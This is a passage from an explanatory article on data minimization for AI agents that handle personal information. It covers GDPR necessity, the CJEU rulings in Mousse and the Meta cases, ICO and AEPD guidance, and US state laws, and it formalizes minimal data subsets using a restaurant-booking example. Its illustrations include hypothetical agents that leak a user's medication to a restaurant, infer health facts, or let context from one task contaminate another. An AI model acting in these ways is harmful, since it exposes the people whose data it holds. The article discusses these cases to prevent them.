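# Data minimization in AI agents that act on personal information

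## What data minimization is and how an AI agent handles personal data

Data minimization is the principle that anyone handling personal data should handle only as much of it as a stated purpose needs. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a phone number, a calendar entry or a diagnosis. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on AI agents by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes the legal requirement that such data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". There is no reason to collect, use or share data that a task does not need, as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The word "adequate" also sets a minimum, since a restaurant that isn't told about a guest's peanut allergy has too little data to serve that guest safely.

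An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for a user by calling tools and exchanging messages with others. Suppose a user gives an agent access to her profile, her mail and her medical notes. The profile holds her name, phone number and home address. The notes record a peanut allergy and a course of antidepressants. She asks the agent to book a restaurant table for Friday and, a week later, a doctor's appointment. The restaurant needs a name, a time, probably a phone number, and the allergy. It doesn't need to know about the antidepressants, but the doctor may well need to. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), which describes an agent that receives only selected data, uses nearly the same two tasks and likewise allows the restaurant to learn about allergies and dietary restrictions but not about other health conditions.

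The user data store is all the information about a user that the agent could access. The task-scoped subset is the part that the system releases for one task. Data minimization in agents consists mostly of selecting this subset.

### What the agent works with

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent more broadly, as any AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Under either definition, the agent relies on a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's only access to the user's data is through its context, the text that the surrounding program assembles before each step: standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, the model's own intermediate notes, and messages from the recipient (the person, service or other agent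 that gets data from the agent). In the simplest design, which Bagdasarian and colleagues use as their baseline, the program puts all of the user's data into the standing instructions and leaves the model to decide what to give out. The mention of the antidepressants is then already in the context when the restaurant asks its first question.

A tool is a function that the program runs when the model calls it, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), an evaluation of agent privacy, gives its agents tools for six services that cover documents, chat, mail, social posts and calendars. Thirteen of the tools find records, eight read them and seven write something. Finding and reading bring data into the context, and writing can send it out again.

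Memory is information the system stores outside the context and puts back in later. The law firm Freshfields counts both short-term and long-term memory among the typical features of agents. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user mentions in one session that they are vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in the next. Unless the user has set a preference against it, the assistant archives the first session, recalls it in the second and uses it to build a model of the user's behavior. Many people would welcome the better suggestions, which is part of what makes it difficult to minimize this data.

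### One allergy, from the mailbox to the log

Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), a law firm's reading of the Spanish guidance, says that planning, memory and tools together change the data lifecycle. For example, the information about the allergy passes through four stages before Friday's dinner, and minimization can fail at any of them.

Acquisition is the step at which data enters the agent's context. The agent searches the mailbox for "allergy" and gets back a letter from the clinic. The task needs only the one line about peanuts, but the rest of the letter, which is about the antidepressants, enters the context too. Tools often return more than the task needs. In *AgentPrivArena*, the search tool for the chat service Mattermost returns whole message bodies, although it is only meant to locate messages. The audit therefore treats every tool result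 as a possible source of personal facts, whatever the tool's label. Agents that operate web pages have the same problem. In an accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen that screen readers also use, the button the agent needs can sit beside sensitive content it does not need. *Minim* (2026) filters these trees by a need-to-know rule. Once surplus data is in the context, the user's privacy depends on the model handling it properly at every later step.

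Use is what happens to the data inside the system. Picking a restaurant whose kitchen can avoid peanuts is a use that the task needs. Inferring from the antidepressants that the user should not drink, and dropping the wine bar from the list, is a use she never asked for, even if the advice is sensible. The ICO warns that agents may infer and use sensitive data, such as data about health, even when their purpose does not involve any. One prototype that Kochar and colleagues built profiled a user's health, money, housing, mental health and job status from eight ordinary web searches, including one for the side effects of the diabetes drug metformin. The user did not directly disclose personal data in any single query. When the user opted out, the system still computed the inferences but did not keep them.

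Disclosure is the step at which data leaves the agent for a recipient. In the reservation form's remarks box, "one guest with a peanut allergy" is enough. An agent that pastes in the clinic's paragraph, with the medication and the date of the last reaction, tells the kitchen far more than the kitchen can use. Tool calls can disclose data too. If the agent searches for "peanut-free restaurants" on an outside service under the user's account, the company that runs it can learn of the allergy before any restaurant does. A recipient may also pass data on. Kochar and colleagues trace a trip booking in which the user's agent hands the job to a travel agent (also software), which calls on a hotel agent and a booking system. All three receive the user's name and dates, though a user typically knows only the first point of contact.

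Retention covers the data that remains in logs, transcripts and memory. Once dinner is over, the system no longer needs to keep the user's allergy for that booking. She may want it on file for next time, but that is a separate purpose, and the choice is hers. For this reason, Kochar and colleagues make deletion the default. Their audit of 30 AI products found that commercial products fall short of that default even in modes meant to be temporary: Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days. The audit relied on the companies' own documentation, so it cannot show whether the controls work as described.

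### Rules that resemble minimization

Several other rules protect the same allergy information and are easy to confuse with minimization. Each case below satisfies either minimization or one of these other rules, but not both.

| Rule | What it requires | A case where it parts from minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Nobody uses data for a purpose incompatible with the one stated at collection | The restaurant takes only a name and a phone number, then sells them to an advertiser |
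| Consent | The person agrees to the processing | The user clicks "allow" and the agent sends her whole medical file to the restaurant, which needs one line of it |
| Confidentiality | Those who hold data keep it from outsiders | The agent loads all her medical notes to book a table and tells nobody |
| Anonymization | Nobody can link the data to a person any more | The agent sends only a name and a time, which is minimal, but the name still identifies her |
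| Least privilege | A program gets only the access rights its job needs | The agent rightly has access to one mail folder, then copies an entire letter from it into the booking |

Purpose limitation and data minimization depend on each other, because data can only be judged necessary for a stated purpose. A company that defines its purpose as "improving services" can call almost any data necessary, and the ICO raises the same concern about overly broad purposes. The task a user gives an AI agent is much narrower than a company's business plan, and Kochar and colleagues propose to judge necessity against that task. They would allow exceptions only with the user's demonstrably informed consent, since in their view routine click-to-agree screens have let companies override minimization for years.

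Anonymization rarely helps with a booking, because the restaurant needs to know who the table is for. A weaker measure is to replace the name with a code. Whether coded data still counts as personal is debated in EU law. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that would clarify when someone can still be identified from coded data.

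Least privilege is the security principle closest to data minimization. The ICO calls managing an agent's access to personal information equivalent to least privilege, which seems slightly too strong. Access rights apply to things like mailboxes, and a task may need only one of the thousands of facts a mailbox can hold, so a developer can get the permissions right and still have most of the minimization left to do.

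### Contextual integrity

None of these rules explains why it is fine to tell a restaurant about an allergy but odd to tell it about antidepressants. Much of the research on agent privacy explains the difference using contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes her starting point as the claim that privacy is about appropriate flows of information, not secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the context in which it occurs.

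The theory describes a flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). Bagdasarian and colleagues give two examples of such terms: confidentiality, under which the recipient will not forward the information, and reciprocity, under which the recipient will share the same information in return.

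Changing one element of an information flow can change whether it is appropriate, even when the fact stays the same. By the ordinary norms of eating out, the agent can tell the restaurant that the user is allergic to peanuts so that the kitchen can keep them off her plate. Telling an advertising firm the same thing is not appropriate, though only the recipient and the terms have changed. If the allergy belongs to a friend who is joining her for dinner and who mentioned it in confidence, the agent should probably ask before it writes anything on the form. The agent can freely tell the user's doctor about both her allergy and her antidepressants, under medical confidentiality.

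For testing, *AgentPrivArena* reduces the theory to one question: is it appropriate for this user to share this fact about this subject with this recipient, through this channel, for this task? The channel and the task roughly take the place of Nissenbaum's transmission principle.

Appropriateness and necessity are separate tests. A clinic may properly hold a patient's full allergy history, but a receptionist who is only assigning a time slot does not need it, so sharing it with the receptionist would be appropriate but unnecessary. If a restaurant's website refuses to continue without a passport number, the number is necessary to finish the task, but hardly anyone would call sharing it appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues apply both tests by asking that their agent share only what the task needs and respect the user's preferences and expectations.

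The theory is difficult to apply in practice because nobody has written down the norms it relies on. Bagdasarian and colleagues call defining them an open problem and instead use a privacy directive, a short instruction that states how freely the agent may share information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that agents can operate in many contexts at once and help shape the settings in which the norms are supposed to apply. According to that paper, it is still contested whether the theory needs to be revised, supplemented or replaced. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the simpler concern that an agent with broad access will carry information between contexts the user keeps separate, such as her private life and her job.

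### Why a form is easier

An online reservation form handles most of data minimization through its fixed fields. Someone at the restaurant decided in advance to include fields for name, time, phone number and dietary needs, and the user can see them and object to any that look excessive. Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argues more generally that older software could do few things in few settings, so hand-written policies and requests for the user's confirmation were imperfect but good enough.

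Kochar and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 Google technical report, list three problems that agents add. Their reasoning is based on how the systems work, and they give no failure rates.

A request in ordinary language does not list the data needed to fulfil it. "Book somewhere nice on Friday for me and Sam" might require the user's calendar, her budget and Sam's diet, or only a name and a time. The ICO observes that language models let people describe tasks much less specifically than traditional programming does. These descriptions leave out details that a form's designer would have had to settle in advance.

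Another problem is what Kochar and colleagues call context contamination, where anything in the context can influence what the model writes later. Suppose the agent handles both errands in one session, starting with the doctor. After reading the medical notes, it asks the restaurant for a quiet corner because the guest has been unwell, although nobody asked for that information and no field existed for it. A form doesn't have this problem because information that nobody enters can't affect the other entries.

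The last problem is that users and developers grant access to tools before anyone knows which ones the task will require. The restaurant might confirm by email, so the agent gets access to the whole mailbox, including messages from the clinic. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that a single instruction can turn into actions across several services. This makes it harder to predict which tools the agent will need. Asking the user for permission at each step would limit access but interrupt them constantly.

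The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access to give an agent. Many wanted the user or the organization to choose upfront what an agent may access for a specific purpose, and some of them suggested that users could grant more access as the system proves reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, because context helps an agent perform better and personalize its results. The ICO itself says organizations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future. A developer following that rule still has to work out whether Friday's booking needs the mailbox.

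## What data protection law counts as necessary

In Europe, whether an agent needs the mailbox to make Friday's booking is partly a legal question. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", and the UK kept the same words in its own version of the law. The article covers all processing, which means almost anything a computer can do with data, including reading it. An agent that takes the clinic's letter into its context therefore processes the letter, even if it repeats none of it to the restaurant.

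### The wording of the test

A booking for "four or five people, one with some allergy" is not adequate, because it doesn't give the kitchen enough detail to act on. Data is relevant when it relates to the purpose, so the user's blood group is not relevant to a table reservation. Most disputes are about the words "limited to what is necessary", since a lot of data is relevant but not necessary. For example, the restaurant could use the user's home address to guess how late she will be, but it can seat her without it.

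Recital 39, an explanatory paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, allows the processing of personal data only where other means could not reasonably fulfil the purpose. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. On this reading, whether a phone number is necessary depends on whether an email address or a message through the booking site would serve the same purpose.

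Article 25(2) applies the test to default settings. By default, the controller (the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data) may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who can access the data. For an agent, that suggests a mailbox connection that starts switched off, or with a search for one message, and that the user can widen, rather than one that starts with the whole mailbox and that the user can narrow.

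The strict wording of data minimization is fairly recent in Europe. *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025), a white paper on US state laws, traces the principle to the Fair Information Practice Principles and the US Privacy Act of 1974. The OECD's 1980 guidelines called for limits on collection and for data relevant to its purpose, but they did not limit collection to what was necessary. The EU's 1995 Directive required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive", and in 2016 the GDPR replaced "not excessive" with "limited to what is necessary". A company could argue under the Directive that a few spare fields did no harm, but the GDPR requires the controller to show why each field is needed.

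### A rail customer's title

The most useful judgment for anyone designing an agent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025). SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before they could buy a ticket. An association called Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, partly because addressing customers by title matched accepted custom. Mousse took the matter to the French Council of State, which referred it to the Court of Justice.

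The GDPR allows processing only on one of the legal bases it lists. Consent wasn't at issue, so the Court looked at two others: that the processing was necessary for a contract with the customer, or for the company's legitimate interests.

For the company to rely on the contract, the data had to be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the service. The company had to show why it could not achieve the contract's main object without the data. It made no difference that the contract mentioned the data or that the data was useful.

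The main object here was a train journey. The Court accepted that the service includes communicating with customers, since the company has to send tickets and announce delays, and that the company may want to do so politely. But it can be polite without knowing a customer's gender, by using a generic greeting. The CJEU's press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) calls this a "workable and less intrusive solution", and SNCF Connect apparently used such greetings already. The Court also noted that a customer who gave the wrong title would, it seemed, get the same journey, which tended to confirm that the company didn't need the title.

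SNCF Connect then offered another purpose at the hearing. Some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender, and gender can matter when assisting disabled passengers. The CJEU did not dismiss this purpose, but held that it did not justify asking every customer, since the company could ask only those who wanted a night train or assistance.

The legitimate-interests argument also failed, because a company can personalize its messages with first names and surnames. The Court declined a request from the French government and SNCF Connect to take national customs into account, because the relevant provision does not mention customs and must be read narrowly. The Council of State later ruled against the compulsory title.

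Processing personal data is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its objective "just as effectively" by less restrictive means, according to the English text of *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment* reproduced by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. If the alternative would work noticeably worse, the controller can still argue that the processing is necessary.

### Two judgments against Meta

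*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, arose after the German competition authority prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites without their consent. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to give users personalized content. The CJEU doubted this. It restated the point in *Mousse*: personalization is not necessary where the company could offer an equivalent service without it. Where a contract bundles several services that can run independently, the company has to justify the data it uses for each service separately.

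That second rule matters a great deal for agents because an assistant nearly always combines several functions, such as booking tables, suggesting restaurants and remembering what the user likes. The user's dining history may be necessary for the suggestions, but it isn't necessary for booking a restaurant she has already chosen, even if both functions are sold under one name. The designer has to ask which function a piece of data serves, and whether the agent could perform the requested function without it.

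The other case concerned the volume of data used. In 2018, Meta introduced new terms that users had to accept to keep using Facebook. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, accepted them and, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), said he then regularly received advertisements directed at homosexuals. In the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court held that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The trade news site PPC Land notes that under the ruling, minimization applies whatever the legal basis, including a user's consent.

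The Court did not say how many months of data would be acceptable, but a developer can take two limits from the case, one on the date of the data and one on its kind. If an agent needs to find out which restaurant the user liked last spring, it can stay within both limits by searching booking confirmations from March to May. Loading every message since the user opened the account would be hard to defend, because it applies neither limit.

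### The Mousse reasoning applied to a booking form

None of these judgments involved an AI agent, so what follows applies their reasoning and is not settled law. Suppose the restaurant's form asks for a title, full name, phone number, birthday and any dietary needs, and has an open box for remarks.

The agent should leave the title blank. A surname is enough to hold the table, so the restaurant doesn't need the full legal name from her passport. An email address would be less intrusive than a phone number, but a call works better if a burst pipe closes the kitchen at six on Friday, so the number plausibly passes the "just as effectively" test. The restaurant probably wants her birthday so it can send her a voucher. That is a separate service, and the agent has no reason to supply the date unless she wants vouchers.

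Disclosing an allergy in a restaurant booking is necessary only because someone with the allergy will eat there. An agent that attaches a standard profile of allergies and mobility needs to every reservation, including those for haircuts and parking spaces, repeats SNCF Connect's mistake of asking every customer for information that only some services, such as night trains, require.

The Court's remark about the wrong title suggests a quick check for the other fields, which is to ask whether the service would go ahead unchanged if the value were false. It would with a false title or birthday. The check can mislead, because a booking with a wrong phone number also goes through, and the problem appears only when the restaurant needs to call. A designer using the check has to consider when someone would actually use the data, as well as whether the form submits.

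If a restaurant's booking form requires a title, such as Mr or Ms, that does not make the title necessary in law, and the restaurant has to justify asking for it. The agent still cannot complete the form without one. One could argue that the agent's purpose is to book this restaurant through this form, which makes the title necessary for the agent even if the restaurant has no right to it. One could also argue that the purpose is dinner on Friday, and that a phone call or another restaurant would serve. The three judgments do not settle this, so the sensible design is to put the question to the user. The Court's remark does not permit the agent to invent a title, because it was evidence about necessity, not advice to customers.

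### Whom the rule binds when the user is a private person

The user usually has no duties under the GDPR, because it does not apply to a private individual's purely personal or household activity. Arranging dinner with her friend Sam is a clear case, even though Sam's diet is Sam's personal data. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. It held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish parish worker who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or a home security camera that filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). A user could also fall outside the exemption if her agent posts the guest list publicly, or if she is a freelancer and it books dinners with clients.

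The GDPR's household exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and follows the controller's instructions. It is unsettled whether the agent's provider is a controller or a processor.

The argument that the provider is a controller seems stronger than the argument that it is a processor, at least for agents that choose their own data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, treats decisions about which data to process, for how long and who gets access as the controller's. The user of an agent makes few of these decisions because the provider makes them when it designs the agent. A provider that uses a customer's restaurant bookings to train its models is also pursuing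 its own purpose. There is still a reasonable argument that the provider is a processor, since the user decides that she wants a table on Friday and the provider carries out her wishes, much as an email host delivers her messages. But the user has none of a controller's duties, so if the provider is only her processor, it is unclear who has to answer for minimization.

The Spanish guidance leaves this open because the AEPD expressly excludes the domestic use of agents, though it notes that compliance questions may arise there too. For organizations, the guidance does define the roles. A company that hires an agent as a service is the controller, and the service is its processor. An outside tool that handles personal data for the task, for example by translating a text, is also a processor. An insurer that receives a claim from a clinic's agent is a separate controller. A site that only returns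 opening hours, with no link to a user, has no data protection role.

By analogy, the restaurant is also a controller with its own duty to minimize. If the agent mentions the antidepressants in the remarks box, the restaurant will hold health data it didn't request and doesn't need. Even the allergy is health data, which the GDPR prohibits processing unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. It is doubtful that an agent's click can express the user's explicit consent. The AEPD lists agents giving consent or entering contracts on a user's behalf as a risk, and it wants some form of control over automated consent.

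The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that organizations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information. It also doubts that members of the public could maintain governance rules for an agent without help, which shifts more of the work to suppliers. This helps little when someone runs an open-source agent entirely on her own laptop. If the author of the software never handles her data, the first party the GDPR binds may well be the restaurant.

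### What the Spanish and UK regulators say about agents

The AEPD's guidance of February 2026 treats an agent as a means of processing, never as a purpose in itself. A developer therefore can't justify a data source by saying that the agent needs it, because the data has to be necessary for the task. Under the guidance, agents should collect only what is strictly necessary for the processing they support, and this limit applies to perception, memory, reasoning and action.

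The AEPD's best example is an organization that wants to know whether one employee is invited to an event. Its agent could download the whole guest list, but that would mean processing everybody else's data. It could instead ask the organizer about that one employee, or use a cryptographic method that returns a yes or no without exposing anyone. The AEPD points out that a human assistant faces the same choice, so minimization depends on the design of the task and the instructions, whether a person or an agent carries them out.

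The guidance also applies the principle within a task. When an agent answers email, it doesn't need the recipient's name to check grammar. It needs the name to send the message, but doesn't need to analyze the content at that step. A system could enforce this by giving each step its own input, and the AEPD suggests that small language models could filter data between steps, though it doesn't measure how well such filters work. The AEPD also sees a possible privacy benefit, since websites may be unable to profile an employee with cookies if an agent visits them in the employee's place.

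The ICO's January 2026 report looks two to five years ahead and is not formal guidance. The ICO says a code of practice on AI and automated decisions will set out clearer expectations. The report's statements about existing law still carry weight as the regulator's view, but developers can't treat it as a list of approved designs.

The ICO warns against access "just in case" and wants a specified purpose for each stage of development and use, since each stage involves different data. It also applies minimization to data that agents infer, which they can produce quickly and in large amounts. It doubts that explicit consent will work for health and other sensitive data unless people have a genuine choice, for example if the service also works properly without that data. It mentions techniques such as selecting tools and databases carefully, masking data, and asking a human before the agent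 opens personal information. It admits that it is unclear what future measures might deliver both good results and appropriate processing.

The European Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council's position on coded data, described earlier, is part of the negotiations over that package. The Commission's proposal would leave Article 5(1)(c) unchanged but add a provision on relying on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, with data minimization among the safeguards. If lawmakers adopt it, providers may find it easier to establish a legal basis, but they would still have to limit the data they process. For now, the existing text and the judgments above apply.

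### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5(1)(c). It has a federal rule for health care under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and a growing number of state laws. The state laws can differ widely, as California's and Maryland's do.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Limit | What the data is measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c) | Controllers of any size | Limited to what is necessary | The purposes of the processing |
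| HIPAA's minimum necessary standard | Health care providers, health plans and their contractors | Reasonable efforts to keep to the minimum necessary | The purpose of the use, disclosure or request |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Businesses above certain thresholds | Reasonably necessary and proportionate | The purpose of collection, or another disclosed purpose compatible with its context |
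| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Companies above certain thresholds | Reasonably necessary and proportionate; strictly necessary for sensitive data | A specific product or service that the consumer requested |

HIPAA is the most procedural of these laws. Its minimum necessary standard requires a hospital to identify which staff need which categories of record, set protocols for routine disclosures, and review unusual ones individually. The hospital can't release an entire medical record under the standard without a specific justification. An agent's designer could take the same approach, with fixed lists of data for common tasks and individual review for rare ones. But the standard exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment, so a clinic may send a specialist far more than the specialist turns out to need. HIPAA also generally doesn't cover software the patient chooses herself. If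 she has her clinic send her notes to an assistant she picked, HIPAA no longer protects that copy unless the assistant is operated on the clinic's behalf.

Under California's regulations, necessity depends first on what an ordinary consumer would expect, given her relationship with the business, the kind of data and how clearly the business disclosed its purpose. It then depends on the minimum data needed, weighed against possible harm to the consumer and the safeguards in place. The regulations give the example of an online purchase, for which a shop may need the order, payment and shipping details, and an email address for the confirmation. This is more concrete for a developer than anything in the GDPR's text.

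Francis distinguishes "procedural" from "substantive" minimization. Procedural rules tie data to the purposes a company has disclosed, while substantive rules tie it to what the consumer asked for. Maryland's law is substantive. For Friday's booking, the test would be whether the allergy is strictly necessary for the table the user requested, and it probably is. The antidepressants would fail that test, however carefully the provider had described its purposes. *Data Minimization*, by the US campaign group EPIC, promotes a similar standard, which also measures data against the product or service the individual requested.

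### The escape through broad purposes

Critics of minimization laws mostly accept the principle but object that a company can satisfy it by choosing a broad enough purpose. Williams and Fitzgerald argue in *Data minimization is the key to a meaningful privacy law* (2024), written for EPIC, that state laws based on disclosure encourage companies to write their purposes as broadly as possible.

Most state laws also allow later uses that are "compatible" with the disclosed purposes, but only California and Colorado define the word, according to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), an industry-side think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The think tank is concerned about legal uncertainty, since nobody knows whether courts will read "compatible" narrowly or broadly. A company that wants to reuse data can also exploit the lack of a definition. The think tank adds that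 these laws permit certain listed purposes regardless of minimization.

European law partly limits how broadly a company can define its purposes. The GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, and in *Mousse* the Court measured the data against the main object of the contract, a train journey, rather than accepting the company's description of its needs. But the Court was stricter about necessity than about purpose. It accepted that polite communication can be an integral part of rail travel, and it repeated that a wide range of interests, including advertising, can count as legitimate. A company with good lawyers can still list acceptable purposes. It must then justify the data for each one separately, which is harder than writing one broad statement of purpose.

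Another criticism concerns enforcement. *Data Minimization's Wolf Problem* (2026) compares minimization standards with the US Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and argues that vague standards protect nobody without concrete rules and meaningful remedies. The title appears to refer to *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949), in which the Supreme Court applied the amendment's core protection to the states but let their courts go on using illegally obtained evidence, a practice that ended in 1961. European remedies can also be slow. Schrems filed his case in 2014, according to the case history in *CJEU*, a notice from noyb, the campaign group he founded. The Court ruled on minimization ten years later.

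*Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (Schneier, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who wrote *Meaningful Data Minimization* (2026) with Woodrow Hartzog. Solove argues that giving people control over their data is not an effective way to regulate privacy. He would hold companies accountable, much as the law does with food and drug makers, through rigorous minimization, fiduciary duties and liability for negligent design. If he is right, an agent that asks for permission whenever it is in doubt is relying on the weaker protection. Asking is still useful, since a user can know things about Friday's dinner that no regulator could, but Solove's argument suggests that the provider should cut the data down before it asks.

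For agents, the dispute over broad purposes is about what the user has requested. If she has requested a table on Friday, only a few lines of data are necessary. If she has subscribed to "a personal assistant that knows you", the provider can claim that her whole mailbox is necessary for that product, even under a rule like Maryland's. The European rule that separable services must each justify their own data favors the narrower reading, as does the AEPD's refusal to count the agent as a purpose. But no court has yet ruled on such an assistant, so the safer choice for a developer is to treat the individual task as the purpose.

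## Working out which data a task needs

A program cannot compute which data is "necessary" for an individual task until the developer decides what counts as success, how much success is enough, and how to judge which of two sets of data reveals more about the user. Finding the necessary data is then an optimization problem. Researchers have worked on versions of it for film recommendations, chatbot prompts and assistants with long memories, and their answers depend heavily on the level of success they require.

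### A definition with a threshold

Let $S$ be a version of the user's data that the system could release for a task. It can leave items out or replace an item with something vaguer. Write $U(S)$ for how well the task goes when the agent has only $S$, $R(S)$ for how much $S$ reveals, and $\gamma$ for the lowest acceptable level of success. A minimal subset is then

$$S^{*} \in \arg\min_{S} R(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(S) \ge \gamma$$

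In words, it is the least revealing version that is good enough for the task. The formula has "$\in$" rather than "$=$" because several versions can tie.

Researchers differ in how they measure the size of $S$ and how much quality they require it to keep. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) counts the items in $S$ and requires $S$ to keep a set share of the quality that the full history gives. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and allows a small loss from the best result that any selection can reach. Items and tokens are easy to count, but neither count measures privacy. "Takes antidepressants" is one item and a few tokens, while a harmless list of favorite starters has more of both.

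The choice of $U$ and $\gamma$ matters even more, because people mean three different things by "necessary". Sometimes the task fails without the data, as a restaurant booking does without a name. Sometimes the task succeeds but the result is worse. If the agent doesn't know that the user dislikes loud rooms, she still gets a table, but possibly next to the speakers. And sometimes the data only makes the task easier. If the agent doesn't have her home address, it has to ask her one question to pick a convenient district, but it still books the same restaurant.

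If the developer sets $\gamma$ at the level needed just to complete the task, the agent gets the name but not her dislike of noise. If the developer sets $\gamma$ at the quality that all her data would give, the agent gets both. It gets the home address only if the developer counts speed or the number of questions as part of success, which is easy to do by accident because a team testing an agent will probably measure both.

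*Mousse* doesn't settle which reading the law requires. Its contract test covers little beyond data the task would fail without, while the phrase "just as effectively" leaves some room for data that improves the result. Neither gives much support for using data that only saves the agent from asking a question.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, grades stored preferences in a similar way. Being vegetarian is always relevant to ordering food, while liking Sichuan cuisine may be relevant to ordering food but is irrelevant to checking the weather. However, these grades describe what a person would call to mind, which only roughly indicates how much worse the task would go without the data.

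### The restaurant booking by hand

Suppose Friday's booking succeeds if the restaurant can find the reservation, contact the user beforehand, keep peanuts out of her food, and know that she is an adult, because the dining room becomes a bar at nine. The table covers her data item by item.

| Item | What happens if the agent withholds only this item | Less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | The restaurant can't find the booking | A friend's surname, if the friend agrees |
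| Phone number | Nothing, if the restaurant has her email address | None that anyone could dial |
| Email address | Nothing, if the restaurant has her phone number | A forwarding address |
| Date of birth | The restaurant may turn her away at nine | "Over 18" |
| Peanut allergy | The kitchen may serve her peanuts | None, since "a food allergy" is too vague |
| Antidepressants | Nothing | Not needed |

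The restaurant therefore needs a surname, "over 18", the peanut allergy, and either the phone number or the email address. This gives two candidate subsets, and the agent can't drop anything more from either. Which one is minimal depends on whether she minds calls or emails more. If she has no preference, both are minimal.

The phone number and email address also show why a program can't test items one at a time. Each looks unnecessary while the other is still there, so a program that tests them separately could delete both and leave the restaurant with no way to reach her. Systems that score each item separately may have this problem. *Minim*, for example, predicts how sensitive each element on a screen is and how necessary it is to the task, and its training penalizes mistakes about necessity more heavily when the content is sensitive. Separate scores suit a button or a private notification,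 but they are an awkward way to express that a task needs only one of two items.

Whether the two are interchangeable also depends on what counts as success. If success includes a last-minute warning about the burst pipe, only the phone number is sufficient.

"Over 18" is an example of granularity. The restaurant only needs to know whether she is over 18. Her date of birth would reveal much more, and banks use it to verify identity. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses four operations to rewrite the data that agents send to tools: removal, generalization, substitution and truncation. In the booking, "over 18" is a generalization, a forwarding address is a substitution, and cutting the clinic's letter down to its line about peanuts is a truncation. A system that can only keep or drop whole items would have to send her date of birth or risk losing the table.

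Removing an item doesn't help if the recipient can infer it from the rest. Suppose she would rather not give her name and books under her friend Sam's, with his permission. If the agent then supplies an email address made up of her first name and surname, the restaurant still learns her name. A work email address would also reveal her employer. $R$ therefore has to measure what someone could infer from all the released items together, which adding up a score for each item will often underestimate.

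Some facts also need other facts to make sense. *Structured Personalization* (Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2025) gives the example of a consultant who has forbidden sharing client names. Her work history mentions a project by its code name, and an agent that doesn't know what the code name means may draw the wrong conclusions. But the record that explains the project also names the client. The paper's method bundles facts that imply one another, then repeatedly adds the bundle that helps the task most, within limits such as "at most three hobbies". In 5,000 simulated problems, this simple procedure reached 99.6% of the best possible utility on average. The simulation used an artificial measure of utility that fitted the method's assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about real assistants. The method also applies its limits before it adds the implied facts, so the client's name could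 apparently still be included with the project.

An average success rate is a bad choice for $U$ when a rare failure is serious. Most dishes contain no peanuts, so an agent that never mentions the allergy will still arrange a good dinner most of the time. If $\gamma$ is a 95% success rate, the formula could classify the allergy as unnecessary data. The developer has to make peanut safety a separate condition that every booking must meet.

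### Searching for the minimum

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) presents a program that searches for the minimal version of a message to a chatbot. The paper covers single messages rather than agents, but its definition has the same form as the one above.

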